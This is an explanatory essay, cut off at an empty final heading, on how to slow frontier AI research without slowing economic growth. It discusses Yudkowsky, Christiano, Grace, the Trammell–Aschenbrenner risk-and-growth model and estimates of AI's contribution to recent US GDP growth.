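# Slowing AI research without slowing economic growth: how to choose and judge targeted measures

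## What it means to slow AI without slowing growth

Economic growth is the rise in the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured as the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP), corrected for inflation. Over the long run, most of the rise in output per person comes from better technology and better ways of organising work. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord credits long-term progress with making people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous. Artificial intelligence is part of that progress, but some people think the most advanced AI systems are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. They want to slow that improvement while the rest of the economy keeps growing at its usual rate or faster.

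Many Americans seem to want both slower AI development and economic growth. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most also rated growing the economy as a highly important aim for the government. A September survey described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted AI stopped altogether, and that most respondents expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. People can support both aims in a survey without giving up either, but a policy may force a trade-off between them.

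### Research, use and the machines they share

How slowing AI affects growth depends largely on which activity is slowed. *Frontier AI research* makes the most capable AI systems more capable, by training larger models, finding better algorithms or refining models after their initial training. Using or selling existing systems is a separate activity. Both need *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used for computing. Training a frontier model means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, which can occupy a large amount of compute for months. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

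*Diffusion* is the growing use of existing AI systems across the economy. A hospital that starts drafting its discharge letters with a two-year-old model adds to diffusion but does not advance the frontier. Diffusion still had plenty of room to grow in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If a good part of AI's economic benefit comes from diffusion, a country could in principle hold back the frontier for a while and still get that part of the benefit.

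Research and use overlap more than these definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve their systems by letting them use more compute on each answer, so capability can rise at the inference stage too. *Automated AI research*, which is frontier AI research done largely by AI systems themselves, also consists largely of inference. The company runs a finished model, which writes code and runs experiments for its successor. Because the same chip can serve an accountant or an automated researcher, a rule that tries to separate research from use has to depend on what the chip is doing.

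People want to slow AI because of dangers that grow with its capability. Bengio and colleagues sort these into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including people losing control of a system), and wider disruption (for instance, of the labour market). They also note that systems improve quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Automated AI research makes this worse if progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability rises, without necessarily stopping it. In the text reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the signatories ask the US government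 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. After a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's head Sam Altman said that society may need time to harden itself against each new level of capability (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Not every expert shares the premise. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2025 workshop, describes the opposing view that AI in the research process is an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

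### Buhler's question

In *How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think...* (2024), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, Jim Buhler asks whether growth is still good if the people worried about AI are right. Buhler starts from two opinions common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. One is that AI progress is acutely harmful because it makes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction more likely. The other is that economic growth, science and non-AI technology are highly beneficial, so long as no such catastrophe happens. These opinions are in tension because general progress also helps the people who build AI.

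AI research and the rest of the economy both need electricity, engineers and capital. A policy that makes any of these *shared inputs* more plentiful helps both. A better electricity grid lowers costs for bakeries and data centres. Good universities produce nurses and machine-learning engineers. When incomes rise, households save more, and some of the savings go into shares in AI companies.

Buhler's first reaction was that this surely could not outweigh the benefits. One can hardly tell most of humanity to wait for better lives because a tiny minority, the AI researchers, would gain from the same improvements. Yet if AI is dangerous enough, there should be some threshold of harm past which slowing everything is worth the price, and Buhler asked how anyone knows that the world has not passed it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already suggested in 2013 that slower economic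 growth might improve the odds of safe AI.)

One participant in the discussion argued that the dilemma need not arise. If the world agreed not to research AI, and could enforce the agreement, other technology could advance without limit and the risk from AI would stay at zero. The reply was that this is true but ignores the actual situation, in which some AI research continues and general progress very likely speeds it up. Both points seem right. On this account, growth is dangerous only because it speeds up AI research, so anything that weakens that effect makes growth safer.

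Another commenter was willing to slow the whole economy for the sake of the species but saw little political hope for it, since the public correctly believes that growth makes the average life better. This commenter had in mind two already popular policies that would slow progress without most of their supporters noticing, but declined to name them in public. Someone replied that if general progress really is bad on balance, one could at least avoid promoting growth, and that there are "very low-hanging fruits" here, but did not name any.

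That omission matters when choosing a policy. Advice to avoid promoting growth applies to both subsidising data centres and repairing rural roads, though the subsidy presumably helps AI researchers much more. Giving up the road repairs as well would sacrifice their economic benefits while barely slowing AI research.

### Changing the order of technologies

Differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives some guidance on how to tell such policies apart. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom reasoned that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be prevented for good, because the world has many independent powers and surveillance is limited. He thought people could still influence how fast each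 technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers have offensive capabilities.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people living through the nineteenth century would have had a much better time, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. A uniform speed-up brings every technology forward without changing the order, so a vaccine that would have arrived after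 a weapon still does. Christiano's argument is about the very long run, and it gives little weight to the people who live in the meantime, for whom a hundred years of extra prosperity is most of the benefit of growth. Still, *High-leverage ways to speed up economic growth*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also favours differential development over faster growth in general, while granting that faster growth might also have large benefits.

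Applying the principle of differential development requires a separate judgment about which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed information technology and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other risks, such as destructive nanotechnology. So a reader who accepted both the principle and Bostrom's 2002 classification would have wanted AI sooner. To support slowing AI, the reader would also have to believe that extra time would make very capable AI safer, and that this benefit would outweigh the harm from leaving other risks untreated for longer.

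People who did hold that belief were reluctant for a long time to act on it. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a community that was willing to try designing a perfectly safe superintelligence but considered slowing the dangerous kind hopelessly ambitious, which Grace thought was inconsistent. The essay uses "slowing down" to mean three things: slower AI progress as a whole (as when funding for the field declines), a shift of people and money from riskier AI work to other work, and a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The steps Grace lists are mostly mundane. Researchers can agree in advance on when to pause an experiment, governments can reduce the compute available for AI through rules on production and trade, and funders can move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones.

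In much of the essay, Grace argues that such restraint is normal. Societies have held back human cloning, genetically modified food, nuclear energy and geoengineering for safety or ethical reasons, despite the money at stake. Human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, were illegal in the United States from the 1970s to the 2000s. The example supports Grace's claim that commercial and medical value does not make a technology unstoppable. It also shows how much harm a slowdown can do when the technology is beneficial.

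Grace uses a small game to answer the usual objection that a careful country or company would only lose to a careless one. Two players each hold ten units of value and choose whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes the other's ten. Under these rules, each player does best by copying the other. If neither builds, each gets 0, whereas building alone has an expected value of −1 (the cost, plus an even chance of gaining or losing ten). If the other player builds, joining in has an expected value of −6, compared with −10 for abstaining.

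If the probability of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*. A player will race even against a cautious opponent when *p* is below 45%, and will never race when it is above 90%. Between those values, mutual restraint is stable if each side can see that the other is keeping to it. Grace says the payoffs are made up, and real companies mostly act as though *p* were far below 45%. The example shows only that whether racing is rational depends on numbers people disagree about, so "the others will do it anyway" is not enough to justify racing.

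Grace offers a hopeful guess that further use of existing techniques at existing scales could do a great deal for medicine and longevity, so a slowdown at the frontier need not mean giving up those benefits. Grace acknowledges that others disagree. Grace also argues that regulators can slow an activity without understanding it. Ignorant regulation slows broad areas of activity every day, usually by accident, and a badly aimed effort near AI would probably slow AI too. This is quite a convincing reply to people who doubt that regulators could slow AI at all. It is also a warning for anyone who cares about growth, because a badly aimed effort would slow other work as well.

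### Two effects of every measure

Judging a measure means estimating how much it changes the speed of frontier AI research and how much it changes the rest of output, compared with what would have happened without it. The rest of output is everything the economy produces apart from frontier research, including the sale and use of existing AI. Frontier research should be left out because a data centre built for training counts towards GDP in the year it is built. If total GDP were used, any limit on research would reduce growth by definition, even if nobody outside the AI companies noticed a difference.

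A *targeted slowdown* is a measure meant to lower the first quantity and leave the second more or less alone. An *AI-neutral growth measure* raises the second and gives little or no help to the first. A *general slowdown* lowers growth or technological progress across the whole economy, AI included. Here is where four familiar cases seem to fall:

| Measure | Frontier AI research | Rest of output |
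|---|---|---|
| Zoning reform that lets cities build more homes | Near zero, perhaps slightly up | Up |
| Faster permits for data centres | Up | Up |
| A limit on automated AI research | Down | Near zero at first |
| A recession | Probably down | Down |

These placements are provisional because they are based on how each measure ought to work, and measurement could change any of them. The table also shows only the direction of each effect, but size matters as much. If two measures each slowed frontier research by a fifth, but one reduced other output by 0.1% and the other by 2%, they would look identical in the table.

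Zoning reform belongs in its row because most of the people who move into new homes have nothing to do with AI. But many AI companies are in or near San Francisco, where housing is very expensive, and cheaper homes there would help them hire. The same reform in a city without AI companies would be closer to neutral for AI.

Faster permits for data centres bring more compute, which their owners divide between research and customers. If nearly all of the new capacity went to inference for hospitals and banks, the direct boost to research would be small, although the revenue could pay for research later. The new data centres also compete with other firms for electricity, which could reduce the gain in the right-hand column.

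A limit on automated AI research should barely change output at first, because customers keep the systems they have. But better systems would arrive later, and so would whatever they add to output. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), a think-tank report, counts faster economic growth among the possible benefits of more advanced AI and advises that any decision to slow its development not be taken lightly. The report also criticizes "pacing" as a vague term that could cover many different policies, and these could differ a good deal in their economic costs.

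A recession reduces output more or less by definition. Its effect on frontier AI research depends on who is paying for the research. Investors who have lost money may stop funding AI companies, but a company with cash could hire engineers laid off elsewhere and buy chips and electricity that other buyers no longer want.

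## Deciding whether slower growth in general would make AI safer

If economic growth itself makes AI more dangerous, then even a recession has some benefit, and people who worry about AI should hesitate before supporting better schools or cheaper electricity. Otherwise, only AI needs slowing. The argument that growth is a danger goes back to a 2013 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The most developed argument on the other side is an economic model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which faster growth usually makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Much of the disagreement is about whether protection against dangerous technology speeds up when the economy does.

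### Research that has to happen in sequence

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that economic growth helps both friendly AI (FAI) and unfriendly AI, but helps unfriendly AI more, which is a problem if the future depends on a race between them. A friendly AI has goals that are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. An unfriendly AI is similarly powerful but lacks such goals. Yudkowsky still calls growth good to a first approximation, and accepts that it may account for most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages.

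On this view, friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can rewrite itself without losing its goals, and perhaps also a way to give it the right initial goals. Each insight in such a theory depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten the work much. Unfriendly AI is easier to assemble from pieces that many people build at the same time, and it probably gains more from computing power. Economic growth supplies more people, money and computers, which speeds up unfriendly AI more than it speeds up the theory. Slower growth would therefore leave more time to develop the theory first. Yudkowsky would have preferred a world heading for unfriendly AI in 2055 to one heading for it in 2035.

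The post also argues that while a richer world has more money for safety research, it has more for the rest of the AI field too. It also produces more geniuses, some of whom will work on unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky was asking whether a good person should take or pass up chances to help growth. He had a few ideas for helping it, such as a road network of self-driving electric cars, and felt some reluctance to promote them. He did not propose causing a recession, since deliberate attempts to slow world growth would probably have very small effects and many would be risky.

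One commenter illustrated a similar worry with a numerical example. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and 1 unit on friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, unfriendly AI arrives in about 35 years.

With or without economic growth, safety researchers in the example have finished 100 of their 2,000 units by the deadline, because growth speeds up both kinds of work equally. Growth just makes the deadline come sooner. This does harm only if something useful happens at a pace that doesn't depend on economic growth. Suppose the safety field also expands by 10% a year because concern about AI spreads from person to person. Without economic growth, safety researchers finish after about 55 years, long before the deadline.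 With growth, they finish after about 40 years, a few years too late.

Another participant made roughly this point about the effective altruism movement, which was then growing faster than the economy. Someone else called this the strongest single argument that growth might be bad, but expected the movement to grow somewhat faster in a richer world. Nobody in the discussion knew how to measure how much faster it would grow.

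### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Paul Christiano replied that the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Whether the world gets friendly or unfriendly AI matters more for future welfare than anything else.
2. This will happen quite soon, and people are already doing relevant work.
3. The result depends mainly on whether someone has a theory that keeps an AI's goals stable.
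4. The main difficulty of that theory, compared with building unfriendly AI, is that the work has to happen in sequence.
5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how much AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano gave each of these at most an even chance, and put the chance that all five hold below 1%. Christiano guessed that if they did all hold, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.00002%. Christiano thought the benefit from growth reducing the risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

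Yudkowsky answered that splitting a claim into a long list can make almost anything look improbable. Someone could have listed everything that supposedly had to go right for a moon landing, left out the alternative routes, and concluded that it would never happen. He dropped the second premise as irrelevant, since more time helps whether the deadline is near or far, and merged the third and fourth into one. He gave odds of 5:1 or 10:1 for the first premise, between 2:1 and 4:1 for the merged one, and at least 10:1 for the last. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives between a half and two thirds, compared with Christiano's 1%.

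Yudkowsky was mainly defending the direction of the effect, though, while Christiano also disputed its size. Even if Christiano's calculation uses Yudkowsky's odds, a year of 1% higher productivity makes the future only about 0.001% worse. Someone who cares only about the very long run could still consider that large. But they would also have to count the other long-run effects of growth, which would need to be only slightly larger to reverse the conclusion. Yudkowsky saw this as the main weakness of the argument and asked for at least one plausible example of such an effect.

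Christiano answered that speeding everything up equally is neutral, so the effect of growth depends on what it speeds up less than the rest. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up accidents and wars less than proportionally. If people are mostly trying to do good things, the net effect should be positive. When pressed for a concrete case involving AI, Christiano imagined someone correctly choosing to wait before running a new system because education and public argument had improved. Christiano also doubted that more researchers would mean less understanding, since nobody thinks that putting more people to work on a dam makes them more likely to finish it before they understand it.

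The dam comparison seems weaker than the rest. Dam builders face inspectors and usually can't sell a dam that nobody understands, whereas an AI company can sell a system that nobody understands if it does what customers want. But Yudkowsky's premise about sequential work has also become harder to defend since 2013. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research as one of three uses for an AI company's compute, alongside capability research and serving customers. It also cites Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. If he is right, more computers would also mean more safety research. Nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the danger.

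### Grace on parallel work, and the effects of a stagnant economy

Katja Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions and argued that growth should make research *less* parallel. Without much population growth, a growing economy means each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence work that would otherwise have been split among several people at once, or left to a successor who had to learn the subject from scratch. A self-driving car, for example, frees the hours a researcher used to spend driving. On this account, growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because everyone can do more before any given date.

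This holds if the number of AI researchers stays about the same as the economy grows. If higher incomes draw many more people and much more money into AI, the field can become more parallel even though each researcher gets more done. Grace also left open the possibility that growth might speed up most activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, which would be a different argument from Yudkowsky's.

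Other commenters doubted that total growth was the right measure. One wrote that research is such a small part of world output that almost any side effect can dominate it. A cold war between the United States and China would slow growth while speeding up military technology, including AI. Another participant preferred high growth with complete peace to the reverse, partly because a company is more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with a limited AI tool. The computer industry had also kept advancing through years when much of the economy stagnated.

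Stagnation might damage safety work directly. Several people expected a poorer or slower-growing society to be more bitter and less cooperative. In a slump, voters may accept more technological risk to restore growth, and they may have less patience and money for people urging caution. One commenter asked whether non-profit organisations, which did much of the safety work at the time, do especially badly in recessions. The discussion offered no data for these guesses about politics, but they make it hard to assume that slower growth would only give safety work more time. A decade of stagnation, with trade wars and shrinking research budgets, could easily be worse for safety than a decade of normal growth.

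### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with each step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare faster and slower growth by adding up danger over the whole future. To follow the model, it helps to separate two kinds of danger, a distinction that Gan credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State risk* is danger that accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. As long as countries keep nuclear arsenals, every year brings another chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* is danger that comes from each step to a more advanced technology, however fast people take it. Training a much stronger AI model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step of this kind. (Gan calls this step hazard.)

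Slowing down spreads the same steps over more time. As Gan points out, this adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make later steps safer. A pause stops new transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

Both kinds of risk contribute to the *hazard rate*, the chance per year of a catastrophe if one hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the *cumulative risk*, *X*, and the probability of surviving is e^(−*X*). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative risk of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.

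Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with state risk only. The hazard at time *t* depends on the level of technology at that time, *A*ₜ, and on nothing else:

δₜ = δ(*A*ₜ)

If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. Cumulative risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*ₜ) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ *Ȧ* d*A*

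Here *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. Because it is in the denominator, advancing faster through any range of technology levels reduces the total.

Suppose the world has to pass through three stages before it reaches safety. The annual hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% in the first stage, 0.5% in the second and 0.2% in the third. If each stage lasts 20 years, cumulative risk is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.16, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe. If growth doubles and each stage lasts 10 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.08 and the chance of catastrophe to about 8%. If growth halves instead and each stage lasts 40 years, the chance of catastrophe rises to 27%.

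People living through the faster version would probably think growth was making things worse, because in year 15 they would face a hazard of 0.5%, compared with 0.1% at the original speed. Growth would have raised the hazard that year without raising the total risk. A world that stopped for good in the first stage would be safer for a long time, since it would take 160 years to accumulate the same 0.16. But the risk would keep accumulating, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

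In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that even in their model, concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. This applies to anyone who cares mostly about people alive today. The model also needs a safe stage at the end. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances, and a temporary burst of growth doesn't change that.

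### How the model changed between 2020 and 2025

The 2020 text of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner's first version, models a more complicated economy, in which inventors can choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. It examines cases in which risk falls, rises or rises very rapidly as the economy grows, if safety spending stays at a constant share of output. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), larger economies in this model carry more risk each year, but faster growth can still be worthwhile because society gets rich enough to turn to safety sooner and spends fewer years exposed.

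By December 2024 Trammell had joined as lead author, and the model no longer included the inventors' choice. In that version, technology advances at a rate set outside the model, and policymakers choose only how much consumption to give up for safety. The paper also treats transition risk separately and finds that this risk could make faster growth either safer or more dangerous.

The December version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) frames its result in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk, which it finds is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off. This framing is more useful for policy than the earlier one because it implies that growth can also be too fast.

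### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The basic model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it might simply go on doing so. The 2024 version therefore adds a planner, standing for society's decisions, who can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. If technology allows consumption of *A* and society keeps a share *x* of it, the hazard is

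δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β

with β greater than both α and 1. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. For a fixed *x*, better technology always raises the hazard. But because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety would become steadily safer.

Whether society does this depends on what people want as they get richer. A second car adds less to a family's life than the first, while the life a catastrophe would end becomes more valuable. So a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the wealth effect. In their model, the planner spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with income a Kuznets curve,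 and some think pollution follows one.

The hazard falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as income rises. The parameter γ measures how quickly, and it has to be above 1. The authors use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. With α = 1, β = 2 and technology growing at 2% a year, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks about 25 years from now, and in the long run declines by only 0.4% of its value each year. Consumption meanwhile grows by 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%, so society gives up more than half of its potential growth for safety. It would be odd to read this as a case for light regulation, and the authors say explicitly that it isn't an argument against regulating risky technology.

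They also calculate that if the world received ten years of technological progress overnight, cumulative risk would fall by 0.011 and the chance of long-run survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. The gain is small because most of it comes from skipping ten years in which the hazard is little more than 0.1% a year.

Policy has to respond well for any of this to work. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. This objection seems especially relevant to AI, where companies and governments often justify speed by pointing to rivals. The wealth effect also requires people to stay in control of the decisions, and in some of the feared AI catastrophes they lose that control.

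Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth can make survival impossible when safety doesn't respond to growth. In their example, the hazard equals the technology level divided by (1 + *t*)², so protection improves only with time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk comes to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows like (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk has no upper limit and survival is impossible. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry, because he saw the safety research of 2013 as advancing mostly with time and hardly at all with money.

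Some protections against a risky technology take time to develop. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis of how fast to scale up such a technology, gives the examples of new laws and of technical remedies such as AI safety research and vaccines. In an extension of its model, a harmful technology can become harmless as people find ways to deal with it, though this may be harder once the technology operates at a large scale. Waiting then gives people time both to learn whether the technology is dangerous and to reduce the danger. But the model is about slowing a single technology, and a general slowdown could delay the remedies too.

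### When faster steps are more dangerous

Much of the danger from advanced AI may be transition risk, which calls for a different hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it depend on the speed of progress as well as on the level of technology:

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *Ȧ*^ζ *x*^β

The exponent ζ determines how the total hazard changes when people take the same steps faster. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. The economist Chad Jones uses models with this property to study how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for growth. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If ζ is above 1, the yearly hazard rises more than in proportion to speed (it is *convex*), so going faster raises the total.

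Suppose that ten risky steps separate the world from safety. Existing dangers carry a hazard of 0.5% a year, and taking one new step a year adds another 1% a year. With ζ equal to 2, taking two steps a year adds 4% a year instead. Cumulative risk at different speeds is then:

| Steps per year | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
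| 0.5 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

The safest speed here is about 0.7 steps a year, and a world going faster than that would be safer if it slowed down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point in general terms in the December 2025 text. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that convex transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, though it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The 2PM essay, which is for business readers, goes well beyond the paper in concluding that caution should change the direction of progress but never slow it. In the table, slowing from two steps a year to one cuts cumulative risk by a third.

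A good policy response can weaken the effect of convexity. In the 2024 version, once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values of β and γ in the paper's simulation, that limit is 5 instead of 1. The limit is higher partly because the same spending on safety can protect against several experiments at once. Testing waste water for new viruses works equally well whether two laboratories or twenty are doing risky work, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The authors concede that their equation overstates such sharing, so the limit of 5 is probably too high.

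Nobody seems to know ζ for AI. There are reasons to think it is above 1, at least when progress is very fast. Developers learn how a model fails by using it for a while, and if the next model arrives before they have learned much, they will know little more than they did when the first one arrived. The same evaluators and security staff also have to cover more releases. But some dangers of a new model probably depend only on what it can do, and would be the same if it arrived a year later and nobody had used the extra time to prepare.

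### Slowing one sector in a growing economy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results are about *sector-neutral* growth, in which every technology that affects the hazard advances together. They say the results don't cover speeding up or slowing down one technology alone. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, they write, may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. In their conclusion, they favour measures against risk that are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress. So a person can accept the whole model, support growth, and still want frontier AI research to go more slowly.

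In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one commenter doubted that the case for acceleration would hold if the peak in AI risk were high enough. The commenter also pointed out that society could put a larger share of its resources into safety without changing the growth rate. They thought most people worried about extinction were already trying to do this.

The size of the peak makes a large difference. The ten-year jump in technology removed 0.011 of cumulative risk. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% over 18 months of full-speed development, or a cumulative risk of about 1.39. On those numbers, a measure that removed just 1% of the risk from AI would do more for survival than ten years of extra progress in everything. Someone who puts the chance of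 losing control at 5% would need a measure that removed about a fifth of the risk to match those ten years, which is much harder but perhaps not unrealistic.

Slowing only AI still adds state risk. Suppose governments hold frontier AI at its present level for two years while other technology advances. If AI would eventually have helped end a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the delay adds about 0.002 to cumulative risk, and even a slight improvement in the safety of later models would make up for it. But existing systems may be dangerous too. If keeping them in use carried a hazard of 1% a month, the limit the AI Futures Project has suggested for each company, the same two years would add 0.24. The pause would then be worthwhile only if researchers used it to make existing systems much safer or to remove a lot of risk from later steps.

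## Measuring how much of present growth comes from AI

Holding back frontier AI for two years would also have an economic cost, some of which could come within months because AI spending now contributes to US growth. Economists' estimates of its share of growth in 2025 and 2026 range from about zero to half, though one well-known figure is 92%. The estimates differ mostly because economists count different things as AI and don't all subtract imports.

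### How AI spending enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up purchases and then correcting for trade:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When a company installs a server in Virginia, the server counts as investment in US GDP even if workers in Taiwan and Mexico made it. Statisticians then subtract its value as an import, because GDP measures only US production. The two entries cancel, so importing the server neither raises nor lowers GDP.

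Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre. *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that computing equipment costs three to four times as much as the building. At the lower ratio, the company spends $25 million on the building and $75 million on equipment. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) reports that about 90% of US high-technology equipment comes from abroad. At that share, $67.5 million of the equipment is imported. Imports don't count towards GDP, so the $100 million investment raises GDP by about $32.5 million.

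The true figure may be a little higher. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and official statistics may miss some of the income that American companies earn on hardware made abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, raise this possibility but don't estimate the amount.

A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If computers make up 1% of GDP and spending on them rises by 40% in a year, they contribute 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If spending then stays at that level the next year, it contributes nothing to that year's growth, however large it is. This greatly affects estimates of what a slowdown would cost.

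### Two quarters worked through

The national accounts don't report AI separately, so economists have to build a measure from other categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a staff note from the US Federal Reserve, adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. It then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because households buy some of them. If capital goods made up 60% of combined imports of capital and consumer goods, for example, the note would subtract 60% of the net computer imports.

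Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives their results for two quarters. The growth rates below were the latest from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, when the note appeared. Like all quarterly figures here, they are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
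| AI-related investment | +0.75 points | +1.18 points |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 points | −0.45 points |
| Net contribution of AI | +0.14 points | +0.73 points |
| GDP growth | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| AI's share of growth | 28% | 35% |
| AI's share without subtracting imports | 150% | 56% |

By this fairly careful estimate, AI accounted for about a third of growth in the first quarter of 2026. BEA later raised its growth estimate for that quarter to 2.5%, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026), a list of successive releases. If AI's contribution stayed at 0.73 percentage points, its share fell to 29%.

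For the last quarter of 2025, AI's share of growth is close to meaningless. BEA first put growth at 1.4%, then revised it to 0.7% and later to 0.5%. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows the latest figure, 0.2%. Dividing the same 0.14 points by the first, third and last of these figures gives shares of 10%, 28% and 70%. When total growth is near zero, almost any contribution can look large as a share, so it is safer to report percentage points.

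Soto and colleagues acknowledge their method's weaknesses. Much software has nothing to do with AI, and some of the power facilities serve factories. They leave out communication equipment, which includes the networking gear in data centres but also mobile phones. One alternative is to extend the trend from before 2023 and count only spending above it, though this gets less reliable over time as other things change.

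### Why the estimates differ so much

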